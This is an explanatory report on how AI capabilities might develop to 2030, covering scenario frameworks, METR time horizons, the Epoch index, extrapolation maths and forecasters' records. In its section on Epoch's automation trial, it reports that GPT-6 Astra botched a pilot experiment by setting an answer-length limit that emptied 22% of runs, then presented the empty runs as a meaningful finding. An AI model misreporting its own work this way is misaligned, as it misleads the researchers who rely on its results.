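# AI progress to 2030: how it could speed up, slow down or change direction, and which professional skills would matter

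## What AI forecasts for 2030 measure, and where AI stands at the end of 2026

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate what AI systems will be able to do by a given date. The year 2030 is close enough to matter to anyone now choosing a course of study, but estimates for it range from AI much like that of 2025 in better products to AI that outperforms human experts at nearly all cognitive work. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence up to October 2025, consulted experts, and could rule out neither end of this range. Their paper, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, is a working paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and its views are the authors' own. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), by the Government Office for Science, which advises the British government, gives a slightly narrower range, in which AI keeps improving in all five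 scenarios and only the speed is uncertain.

### Forecasts and scenarios

A forecast is a statement of what will happen by a date, ideally with a probability. An example is "There is a 70% chance that by the end of 2030, AI will succeed half the time at software projects that take a skilled person a month." In 2031 anyone can check whether this happened, and a person who makes many such forecasts builds a track record.

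A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, usually without a probability. People use scenarios to test plans, for example by asking whether a training programme would still make sense in that future. The Government Office for Science prefers scenarios for AI because more data cannot remove the uncertainty, and even the list of possible outcomes is incomplete. Readers can easily assume that each of four scenarios has a 25% chance, but scenarios aren't meant to show likelihood.

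Hobbs and colleagues sort the possible futures into four classes and compare each with a past technology. In the first, progress stalls because current methods hit a hard limit soon after 2025 and nothing replaces them. Airliner speeds followed this pattern, rising quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then staying at about 500 knots because drag climbs steeply near the speed of sound. In the second, progress slows because researchers have already made the easy discoveries, as happened with antibiotics, which were discovered rapidly from the 1940s to the 1960s and less often afterwards. In the third, progress continues, as it did under Moore's law, with computer chips doubling in power roughly every two years for five decades. In the fourth, progress accelerates, as it did in DNA sequencing, where costs fell faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020 as new methods replaced old ones.

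All four shapes have occurred in the analogues, but this doesn't tell us which shape AI progress has. An observer in 1955 could not have predicted the plateau in airliner speeds from a chart of past speeds without some knowledge of drag. The analogues are useful for identifying causes to look for in AI (a physical limit, a shortage of easy discoveries, a new method). Air travel also kept growing for decades after aircraft stopped getting faster, and Hobbs and colleagues similarly assume that businesses will keep finding uses for AI even if its capabilities stop improving.

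The paper gives the classes no probabilities. The closest it comes is a remark that the experts consulted for it mostly described performance levels for 2030 that fit "slows" or "continues". Some of them thought AI beyond human level by 2030 was plausible, while others doubted it would arrive even within decades.

The other two sets of scenarios often used in planning cover more than the technology. The Government Office for Science starts from six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls and can afford it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, how far it displaces labour, and how well countries cooperate. For the first version, in 2023, its staff and more than 70 experts took five uncertainties with two extremes each, which made 32 combinations. They removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and voted for the five most informative. The 2026 version has a sixth uncertainty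 because the office split labour displacement from adoption. How many people use AI is a separate matter from what it does to their jobs. Two of the five scenarios have the same level of capability, but people stay involved in most tasks in one, while AI pushes them out in the other. The office deliberately left British policy responses out of the scenarios so that officials could use them to test their policies.

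The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) has a simpler design. It builds four scenarios from two variables: whether AI advances exponentially or incrementally, and how many workers have the skills to use it well. In the scenario called "Stalled Progress", AI advances steadily but the economy stalls for lack of skilled workers, which is a different event from a stall in the OECD paper's sense. Neither the British office nor the Forum presents its scenarios as predictions.

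### What pushes AI forward, and how to measure it

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models and to test research ideas. The compute behind frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, has more than quadrupled each year since 2010, according to figures that Hobbs and colleagues take from the research group Epoch AI. Better methods, known as algorithmic progress, halved the compute needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Much recent effort has gone into agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as a web browser or a code editor to carry out tasks over many steps with little human help.

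Forecasting AI progress requires a measure that rises as AI improves. Single benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks) work poorly because models reach the top score within a year or two, and the test can then no longer distinguish between them. Forecasters mostly rely on two measures that stay useful for longer. A third kind of test, based on real professional work, is more relevant to workers.

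### The time horizon

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, devised the time horizon. It estimates how long skilled people take to do each task in a set, mostly in software, and runs a model on the same tasks. The time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. At that rate, a one-hour horizon means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself takes.

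By this measure, frontier models went from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold rise, according to the Government Office for Science, which used METR's data. The February figure is out of date because it predates the leading models of late 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The Government Office for Science had already noted early signs that models could do tasks lasting weeks.

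Even the old reading changes how the OECD classes should be used. For a future in which progress stalls, Hobbs and colleagues assumed a software time horizon of 4 hours in mid-2030, double the 2025 level. Models passed that mark within months. Progress could still stall, but AI would now plateau at a much higher level than their paper assumed, so a stalled future no longer means AI as it was in 2025.

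The measure has limits. Employers expect far more than success half of the time, and the horizon is shorter at a stricter rate, such as 80%. The tasks also have clear goals and checkable results. Progress tends to be fastest on such tasks because developers can train models by automatically rewarding right answers. The horizon has been very different in other fields. The figures that Hobbs and colleagues doubled for their stalled future imply that in 2025 models could complete two-hour software tasks, but only tasks of about a minute and a half when operating a computer through its screen.

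That weakness has since shrunk. OSWorld 2.0 tests how well a model can operate a computer as an office worker would. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 72.6% on the test and took roughly 40 minutes per task. The previous model scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. These figures are the machine's running time, so they can't be converted into a time horizon, but the improvement shows that a low measurement in one field can be a poor guide to performance there a year later.

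### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Where METR follows one kind of task, Epoch AI merges 41 benchmarks into a single scale. The difficulty is that no model has taken every test, and the models of 2023 and 2026 have hardly any useful tests in common. Schools have a similar problem when they compare pupils who sat different exams, and Epoch AI borrows the solution, a statistical method by the name of item response theory. The method estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark at the same time, from all the known scores. In the usual form of such a model, the expected score is

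$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. If capability equals difficulty, the expected score is one half. Overlap does the rest: an old model and a middling one share some tests, the middling one and a new one share others, and so the old and the new end up on one ruler. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses the resulting series for simple forecasts and as a way of detecting a sudden acceleration.

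The numbers on the ruler are a matter of choice. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the makers fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 150. The issue of Epoch AI's newsletter for November 11, 2026 put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, a record, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within a week, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

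A rise from 150 to 174 on the index means that a model does better on harder benchmarks, but what else it means is unclear. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the steps from 85 to 100 and from 115 to 130 are numerically equal only because of how statisticians built the scale. Equal steps on the index do not necessarily represent equal gains in ability either, so a straight line on its chart is weaker evidence of steady progress than it looks.

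Small gaps between models deserve little attention, since even scores for the same model differ between reports. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, while *The Epoch Brief* for October 23 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gave it 166. An overall score also doesn't show how a model's performance varies by subject. When GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, Lee reported that it scored 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 led with 167. Scores by subject are more useful to someone wondering about a particular profession.

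### Tests on real professional work

The best-known test of this kind is OpenAI's GDPval, which consists of tasks from 44 occupations, including industrial engineering and nursing. Experts in each field compare an AI's output with a human professional's. In 2025, they judged the leading model's output to be as good as or better than the human's 47.6% of the time, which Hobbs and colleagues describe as near parity.

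Near parity on GDPval is a narrower achievement than it sounds, because all the tasks are digital and precisely specified, whereas professionals spend much of their day finding out what the task is. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, object to GDPval's choice of fields in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. GDPval selects fields by economic weight, but they expect the effects of AI to be concentrated in far fewer areas, since many tasks cannot justify the price of the best models. Their own benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology, and deliberately omits government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra led it in late November 2026, though it did poorly on software engineering. The benchmark is good for tracking frontier models but is of little use to civil servants or estate agents.

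Epoch AI instead tried to automate its own staff's work. In February 2026, Epoch researcher Anson Ho gave AI his own tasks. It failed all of them, though he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. Epoch then designed a larger trial, which Mantell and Stewart describe as testing six models on 11 realistic tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The models had to gather context and use tools, and staff graded the results against the standard for a human employee.

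*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the marking criteria on average. A manager would still have rejected every piece of work or sent it back, and the criteria that the models met may have been the easier ones, so the score doesn't show that AI could do 65% of the job. Models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse where they had to use judgement or learn a house style from examples.

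While running a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the empty runs as an important finding about what those models could do. A competent junior researcher would probably have noticed the mistake, but could not come near the 98% that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems.

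When Hong repeated the exercise in November 2026 with six newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, none met the employee standard. But Hong and colleagues had to drop a basic chart-making task from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Their explanation seems right. When a model falls below the standard, a person must check and repair everything, so the saving is modest. Once a model reliably meets the standard, people hand the task over. If so, scores can rise for a long time while a job changes little, and then people can hand over part of the job quite suddenly.

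AI performance on long-running work is similarly uneven. The ORGWorld benchmark tests AI agents in simulated nine-hour workdays, in which duties change and agents must follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%. Capability therefore depends heavily on the model, and an office with a cheaper or older one may see very little of the ability described in headlines. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, has called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". AGI, artificial general intelligence, commonly means AI that matches people at most economically valuable work, and "jagged" means that it performs superbly in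 some areas and falls short of people in others.

These measures largely leave out social and physical work. The OECD's own capability indicators cover both, rating AI on nine abilities from 1 to 5, where 5 is human level. For late 2024, they put language at 3 but social interaction, physical manipulation and robotic intelligence at 2. These ratings come from a panel of specialists, are now two years old, and are much too coarse to show a trend. Hobbs and colleagues expect physical skills to keep improving more slowly than cognitive ones unless a breakthrough comes. GDPval includes nurses among its 44 occupations but tests only the part of nursing done on a screen. A nurse or an electrician can learn much less from a record score than a programmer can.

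## How a trend is extended to 2030, and how small assumptions change the answer

To extend a trend to 2030, a forecaster chooses a measure, estimates how long it takes to double, and assumes how that doubling time will change. The forecaster can estimate the initial doubling time fairly well from data, but the assumption about how it will change rests on a judgement about causes and can alter the 2030 forecast by a factor of a thousand.

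The usual measure is METR's time horizon. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs" (quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*).

### From test results to a doubling time

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, or a researcher's estimate if nobody succeeded. An AI agent then tries each task several times. In a note from March, METR (2026) gives the curve that it fits to the results:

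$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the model succeeds at a task of length $t$, $h$ is its 50% horizon, $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped curve as in Epoch AI's index. When $t = h$ the bracket is zero and $p$ is one half. Setting $p$ to 80% and solving for $t$ gives the stricter horizon:

$$h_{80} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

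If $\beta$ is 0.86, for example, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% one.

METR next plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling makes a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) put the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR uses an exponential curve because linear and hyperbolic curves fitted the same data much worse. METR rejected an S-shaped curve because it had seen no slowdown, and because the early part of such a curve looks exponential. For that second reason, a good exponential fit to past data cannot rule out a slowdown that hasn't started.

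### The formulas

If the doubling time $d$ stays constant, a horizon of $H_0$ today becomes, after $t$ months,

$$H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$$

Doublings may lengthen, if compute or new ideas run short, or shorten, if AI takes over more of AI research. Suppose each one takes $r$ times as long as the last. The first takes $d$ months, the second $dr$, the third $dr^2$, and $n$ doublings together take

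$$T = \frac{d\,(r^n - 1)}{r - 1}$$

To project, one sets $T$ to the months available, solves for $n$, and multiplies $H_0$ by $2^n$.

### A worked example

The Government Office for Science cites METR's time horizon of 12 hours for February 2026, which is the figure for Claude Opus 4.6. June 2030 is 52 months later. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 30% longer than the one before, the number of doublings $n$ satisfies $1.3^n = 1 + 0.3 \times 52/4 = 4.9$, so $n$ is about 6.06 and the horizon reaches roughly 800 hours. The table gives the results for this rule and six others, counting 2,000 hours as a working year.

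| First doubling | Later doublings | Horizon in June 2030 | In working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | each 30% longer | 265 hours | 7 weeks |
| 4 months | each 30% longer | 800 hours | 5 months |
| 7 months | the same | 2,070 hours | 1 year |
| 7 months | each 10% shorter | 91,000 hours | 46 years |
| 4 months | the same | 98,000 hours | 49 years |
| 3.6 months | the same | 268,000 hours | 134 years |
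| 4 months | each 10% shorter | infinite from June 2029 | none |

All seven rows start from the same measurement, and people who follow AI closely could defend any of the first six. Even cutting the doubling time by about twelve days, from 4 months to 3.6, nearly triples the result.

Two forecasters can also reach similar figures for 2030 from different assumptions. One who starts with a seven-month doubling time and expects it to shorten gets 91,000 hours, and one who expects a steady four-month doubling time gets 98,000. Their forecasts for June 2028 differ much more, at about 350 and 1,500 hours respectively, so measurements in 2028 could show which was closer.

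An error in the starting figure changes the forecast less. If the true horizon in February 2026 was 6 hours instead of 12, and the doubling time is constant, every later milestone arrives four or seven months later, depending on the doubling time used.

In the last row, the doublings take 4 months, then 3.6, then 3.24, and so on. Their total length never exceeds $d/(1-r)$, which is 40 months, so the formula fits infinitely many doublings into the time before June 2029. Real models cannot improve this way, because developers would have to train and release a better model in less than six days for the thirtieth doubling. Nobody could check the result either, because no person has done a million-hour task for comparison.

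The row does have a sensible reading. If doublings kept shortening at this rate, the horizon would reach a working year in late 2027 and a 40-year career in the summer of 2028, passing every length of practical interest well before the limit. It is also not absurd for an AI to have no maximum task length. Someone who can run a one-year project can usually learn whatever a three-year project needs, and an AI with that ability might not have a finite horizon either. But the formula is not evidence that AI will reach that point by 2029, because the date depends on the 10%, which is an assumption.

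### The OECD's version

Hobbs and colleagues made the same kind of projection in an annex to their OECD paper, starting from GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes and a seven-month doubling time. They projected the horizon for software tasks in mid-2030 under four scenarios. If progress stalls, the horizon doubles once more and stops at 4 hours. If progress slows, each doubling takes 30% longer and the horizon reaches 2 days. If the current pace holds, it reaches 24 days. If progress accelerates, each doubling takes 10% less time and the horizon exceeds a month.

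The annex never defines a day, but its arithmetic only works with 24-hour days, so anyone who reads its figures as eight-hour working days underestimates them by a factor of three. It cuts off all projections at one month, which it sets at 43,830 minutes, or 730.5 hours, the length of a calendar month including nights and weekends. Likewise, 137 minutes doubled eight times is 585 hours, or 24.4 days of 24 hours. A person working eight hours a day would need 73 days to do a task of that length, about three and a half months of work. The "2 days" of the slow future are about six working days.

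The cut-off leaves out even more in the accelerating future, where the 10% rule gives roughly 90,000 hours by mid-2030 but the paper reports only ">1 month". Hobbs and colleagues stop at a month because they think the measure no longer indicates capability beyond that point. They also call the 10% "relatively arbitrary" and test other values. If each doubling took 30% less time than the one before, their accelerating future would arrive in 2027. At 3% less it could arrive in 2034, and with no shortening, in 2037.

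The annex's text gives GPT-5's horizon as 217 minutes, which could mislead a reader who wants to redo the calculations. The annex's table correctly gives 137 minutes, which matches METR's figure of 2 hours 17 minutes and is the only one of the two numbers that reproduces the projections.

AI has already passed the 4-hour software horizon that the OECD paper gives for 2030 if progress stalls, and it may also have passed the 48 hours given for slowing progress. From 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon would reach 48 hours in October 2026 if it doubled every four months, or in April 2027 if it doubled every seven. The faster rate looks more likely, because the horizon rose more than fivefold in the roughly six months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, and seven-month doubling would not even have doubled it. If the faster rate held, AI reached 48 hours more than three years early. At that rate, it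 would not reach the 585 hours given for continuing progress until around the end of 2027.

### Too few long tasks

Nobody can confirm the 48-hour figure directly, because METR's test has too few hard tasks left. The test has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and METR has warned on its website since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

The 12-hour figure in the worked example is itself uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives it a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If the doubling time stays at seven months, that interval becomes about 900 to 11,400 hours in June 2030.

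Reasonable choices in the analysis also change the figure. In METR's March note, Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes if one counts only tasks that METR has kept private. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, even though this improved its results. The occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve and stretched it towards longer tasks. Removing them made the curve steeper, which also almost doubled the 80% horizon.

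The doubling time is less sensitive to errors in the human times than the horizons are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that affects all models alike moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. Over 52 months, though, even a 10% change in the doubling time makes a large difference to the projected horizon, as a comparison of the rows for 4 and 3.6 months shows.

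A deeper problem is that some doublings of the time horizon may be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI with each doubling of the time they take a human. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This casts doubt on the fastest estimates, because almost three of the roughly seven and a half doublings between March 2024 and February 2026 were in this easier range.

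On November 20, 2026, METR updated its time horizon measure by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that need judgement. METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The update supports extending the trend for tasks whose results a computer can check, but gives little reason to extend it to other tasks.

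### Where the trend line starts

Forecasters who use the same chart get different doubling times because they start their trend lines in different years. METR (2026), in its January revision of the measure, found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated about 185 days for 2024 alone and 135 for 2025 up to August. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, put recent growth at about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with threefold before 2024 (doubling every 7.6 months).

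The two readings that the Government Office for Science cites give an even steeper trend. Going from 4 minutes to 12 hours in 23 months means doubling every 3.1 months. Extended to June 2030, this gives 1.5 million hours, or 750 working years. The arithmetic is correct, but the result is worthless as a forecast because anything unusual about either reading distorts a line drawn through only two points.

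Averaging over more years only partly solves the problem. A trend line that starts in 2019 rests on more models than one that starts in 2024, but it describes current methods less well because it mixes periods in which developers used different methods. The later start leaves few models to measure, and METR's first hint of a speed-up came from just six data points. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the pace will drop again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by rewarding success) takes up a sizable share of compute spending and developers can no longer expand it so quickly.

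Four months probably describes the past two years better. Extending it to 2030 is a much bolder assumption, because a fast period of about two years would have to last more than four more years.

### Succeeding half the time

A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon does not mean that it has an even chance at each one. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knows which tasks GPT-5 reliably completes can hand those over, even though its average success rate is low.

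Without that knowledge, the 80% horizon is more relevant. Hobbs and colleagues put 80% horizons at a fifth to a tenth of 50% horizons. In the row with a constant seven-month doubling, the 50% horizon in June 2030 is one working year, so the 80% horizon would be 5 to 10 weeks. If that ratio stays the same, 80% success at a given task length comes 16 to 23 months after 50% success.

Many jobs need more than 80% reliability. If $\beta$ is 0.86, METR's formula puts the 99% horizon at about 1/200 of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have a 99% horizon of less than 4 minutes. The formula fits worst in this part of the curve, because models sometimes fail at very easy tasks. METR reports no 99% horizon, since measuring one accurately would take many more tasks. It expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at lower reliability, but has not measured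 it.

### Other fields, and real work

In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the organisation estimated horizons for fields outside software from less reliable data, and Hobbs and colleagues took their figures from it:

| Field | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 741 minutes | 2.5 months |
| Software engineering | 137 minutes | 7 months |
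| Mathematics problems | 119 minutes | 2.9 months |
| Driving | 93 minutes | 20 months |
| Web navigation | 2.5 minutes | 5 months |
| Operating a computer | 1.8 minutes | 4 months |
| Simulated robot arm | 1.8 minutes | 6 months |

In 2025 the horizon for driving was about 50 times that for operating a computer. If both trends continue, the OECD paper projects that by mid-2030 the horizon will be one day for driving and more than a month for computer use. In that case, ranking the two fields by their 2025 levels would give the wrong order for 2030. The computer-use projection needs caution because the trend starts with tasks of under two minutes and would have to hold while the horizon grows more than ten-thousandfold.

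The gap between tests and real work may matter more than the gaps between fields. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how the company's agents perform in its own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents complete, without human help, 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of very roughly two or three hours, compared with 12 hours on METR's tasks nine months earlier. Results also vary widely by task. The agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

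*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such company data with extrapolations of METR's measure. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolated horizons are themselves estimates, which Naam took from conversions of Epoch Capabilities Index scores, so the exact ratios are not very reliable. But one would expect a large gap, because METR's tasks are self-contained, while a company's real tasks depend on its own code, earlier decisions and unwritten habits.

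How much this changes a forecast depends on whether the gap is stable. A constant factor of 33 is about five doublings, which delays every forecast date by 20 months at the faster rate and 35 at the slower. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations did. Four months at one company are too little to establish a trend, but if the gap keeps widening, the horizon for real work has a longer doubling time, and the worked example shows how much that matters by 2030.

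### From a horizon to a job

METR warns against concluding that AI could do a year of anyone's job, even if the projection of 2,070 hours comes true. The human task times it uses come from people who are new to the project, such as a freelancer or a recent hire, who take longer than a colleague who knows it well. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and have goals that no program can score, and Kwa and colleagues found that AI does much worse on messier tasks.

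A job may also not require a long horizon. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the problems are independent. Much of an accountant's year is similar, with many short pieces of work and a few long ones. AI with a horizon of a few hours could take over most of the short pieces if it were reliable enough and had access to the client's records. But an engineer debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes another fault, has a long task in METR's sense.

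For these reasons, there is no agreed horizon at which AI can do a job. The OECD paper stops at a month because it treats the measure as unreliable beyond that point, and it gives no evidence that jobs change at that length. Other things can matter more than task length. For example, a longer horizon alone would not have enabled the models Hong tested to write in Epoch AI's house style.

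## How earlier forecasts of AI and of jobs have fared

Nobody can check a projection for 2030 yet, but many older forecasts of AI have reached their target dates. Panels of forecasters have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Individuals who made bold, widely quoted predictions about AI or jobs have mostly named dates that were too early.

### One group's changing dates

The AI Futures Project puts dates on its forecasts, revises them every few months and explains why, so its record is unusually easy to follow. Its best-known work, the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), described how AI might automate coding in early 2027 and reach superintelligence, far beyond the best humans at every cognitive task, by the end of that year.

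Many people misread the title of *AI 2027*. Its authors thought 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later. A forecaster can give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still expect the event to come after 2029. In an August 2026 AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, co-author Eli Lifland says 2027 was lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. He says Kokotajlo's median had moved later by the time they published, but moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting.

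The group's later forecasts use three milestones, in rising order of difficulty:

- An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- With a superhuman AI researcher, the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- Top-expert-dominating AI matches or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work.

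AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the April model had. The delay came more from a change in the model than from new data. In the new model, AI speeds up AI research less before it can do all the coding. Lifland's own median forecast became 2032, with a 10% chance of automation by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would not happen until after 2085.

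Two months later, the group graded its scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) and found that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, the scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The 65% figure gives each category of prediction equal weight. Weighting each prediction equally instead produces a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In July, with more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their figure to about 75%.

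In the scenario, AI advances from automated coding to superintelligence between 21 and 33 months after publication. Even at 65% of that pace, it would do so between 32 and 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, the period would be August 2027 to December 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in compute and staff to slow, so they settled on mid-2028 to mid-2030. The grading is therefore weak evidence that such AI is decades away.

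In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both now thought METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one, because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. At a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

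By August the group had a method that doesn't need a guess about the required horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start from the factor $u$ by which AI speeds up coding at AI companies. They assume that the gain, $u - 1$, doubles every $d$ months until the factor reaches the level $U$ of an automated coder. The time left is

$$T = d\,\log_2\frac{U-1}{u-1}$$

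Kokotajlo estimated that AI doubled coding speed ($u = 2$), that the gain doubled every five months and that an automated coder would mean a factor of 20. This gives 21 months, or May 2028. Each author then weighed this method against two others, based on time horizons and on revenue, and adjusted the result by judgement. The medians for the automated coder moved as follows:

| Forecast published | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
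|---|---|---|
| By January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The largest change came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give top-expert-dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Their main new evidence was METR's estimate of the pace of progress at Anthropic, from which they infer that AI currently makes AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it was historically. Under their most aggressive model in August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

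The April forecast of mid-2028 was for an automated coder, while the November forecast of 2027 was for a superhuman researcher, which is harder to build. Comparing the two dates therefore understates the change. In August, Lifland's median for an automated coder was January 2030, so Lifland's view moved at least two years earlier in less than three months.

An outcome that a model gives a 4% probability can happen even if the model is right, but it is also a reason to distrust the model. If someone in August had seen a 10% chance that the model was badly wrong, and a 40% chance of such a speed-up if it was, then after the speed-up they should have put the chance that the model was wrong at slightly over half. The 1.7 may also be too high, since METR's own range for the overall pace was 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error in their model without reaching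 a firm conclusion, yet an adjusted version, with a median of February 2027, is one of the methods behind the new forecast. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The authors' agreement with one another adds little confidence, because they share the same few pieces of evidence.

### Forecasting panels

Forecasting panels often include superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events such as elections and wars. In 2022 a tournament collected forecasts from 169 people, who were either superforecasters or experts on various risks to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions that have answers so far. Four of them concerned AI's results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts had given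 the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. For the Olympiad result alone, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%.

The same people overestimated green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual total was 0.01 million. So general pessimism about technology doesn't explain their errors on AI. Across all 38 questions, neither individual forecasters nor their combined median beat a rule that just extended the current trend.

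More recent panels have a mixed record:

| Forecast | Median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified score at the end of 2025 | 88% | 81% |
| OSWorld score (computer use) at the end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench score (computer security) at the end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming) at the end of 2030 | 33% | 33% by about the end of 2025 |
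| Year in which AI solves a problem like the Millennium problems | about 2054 | 2026 |

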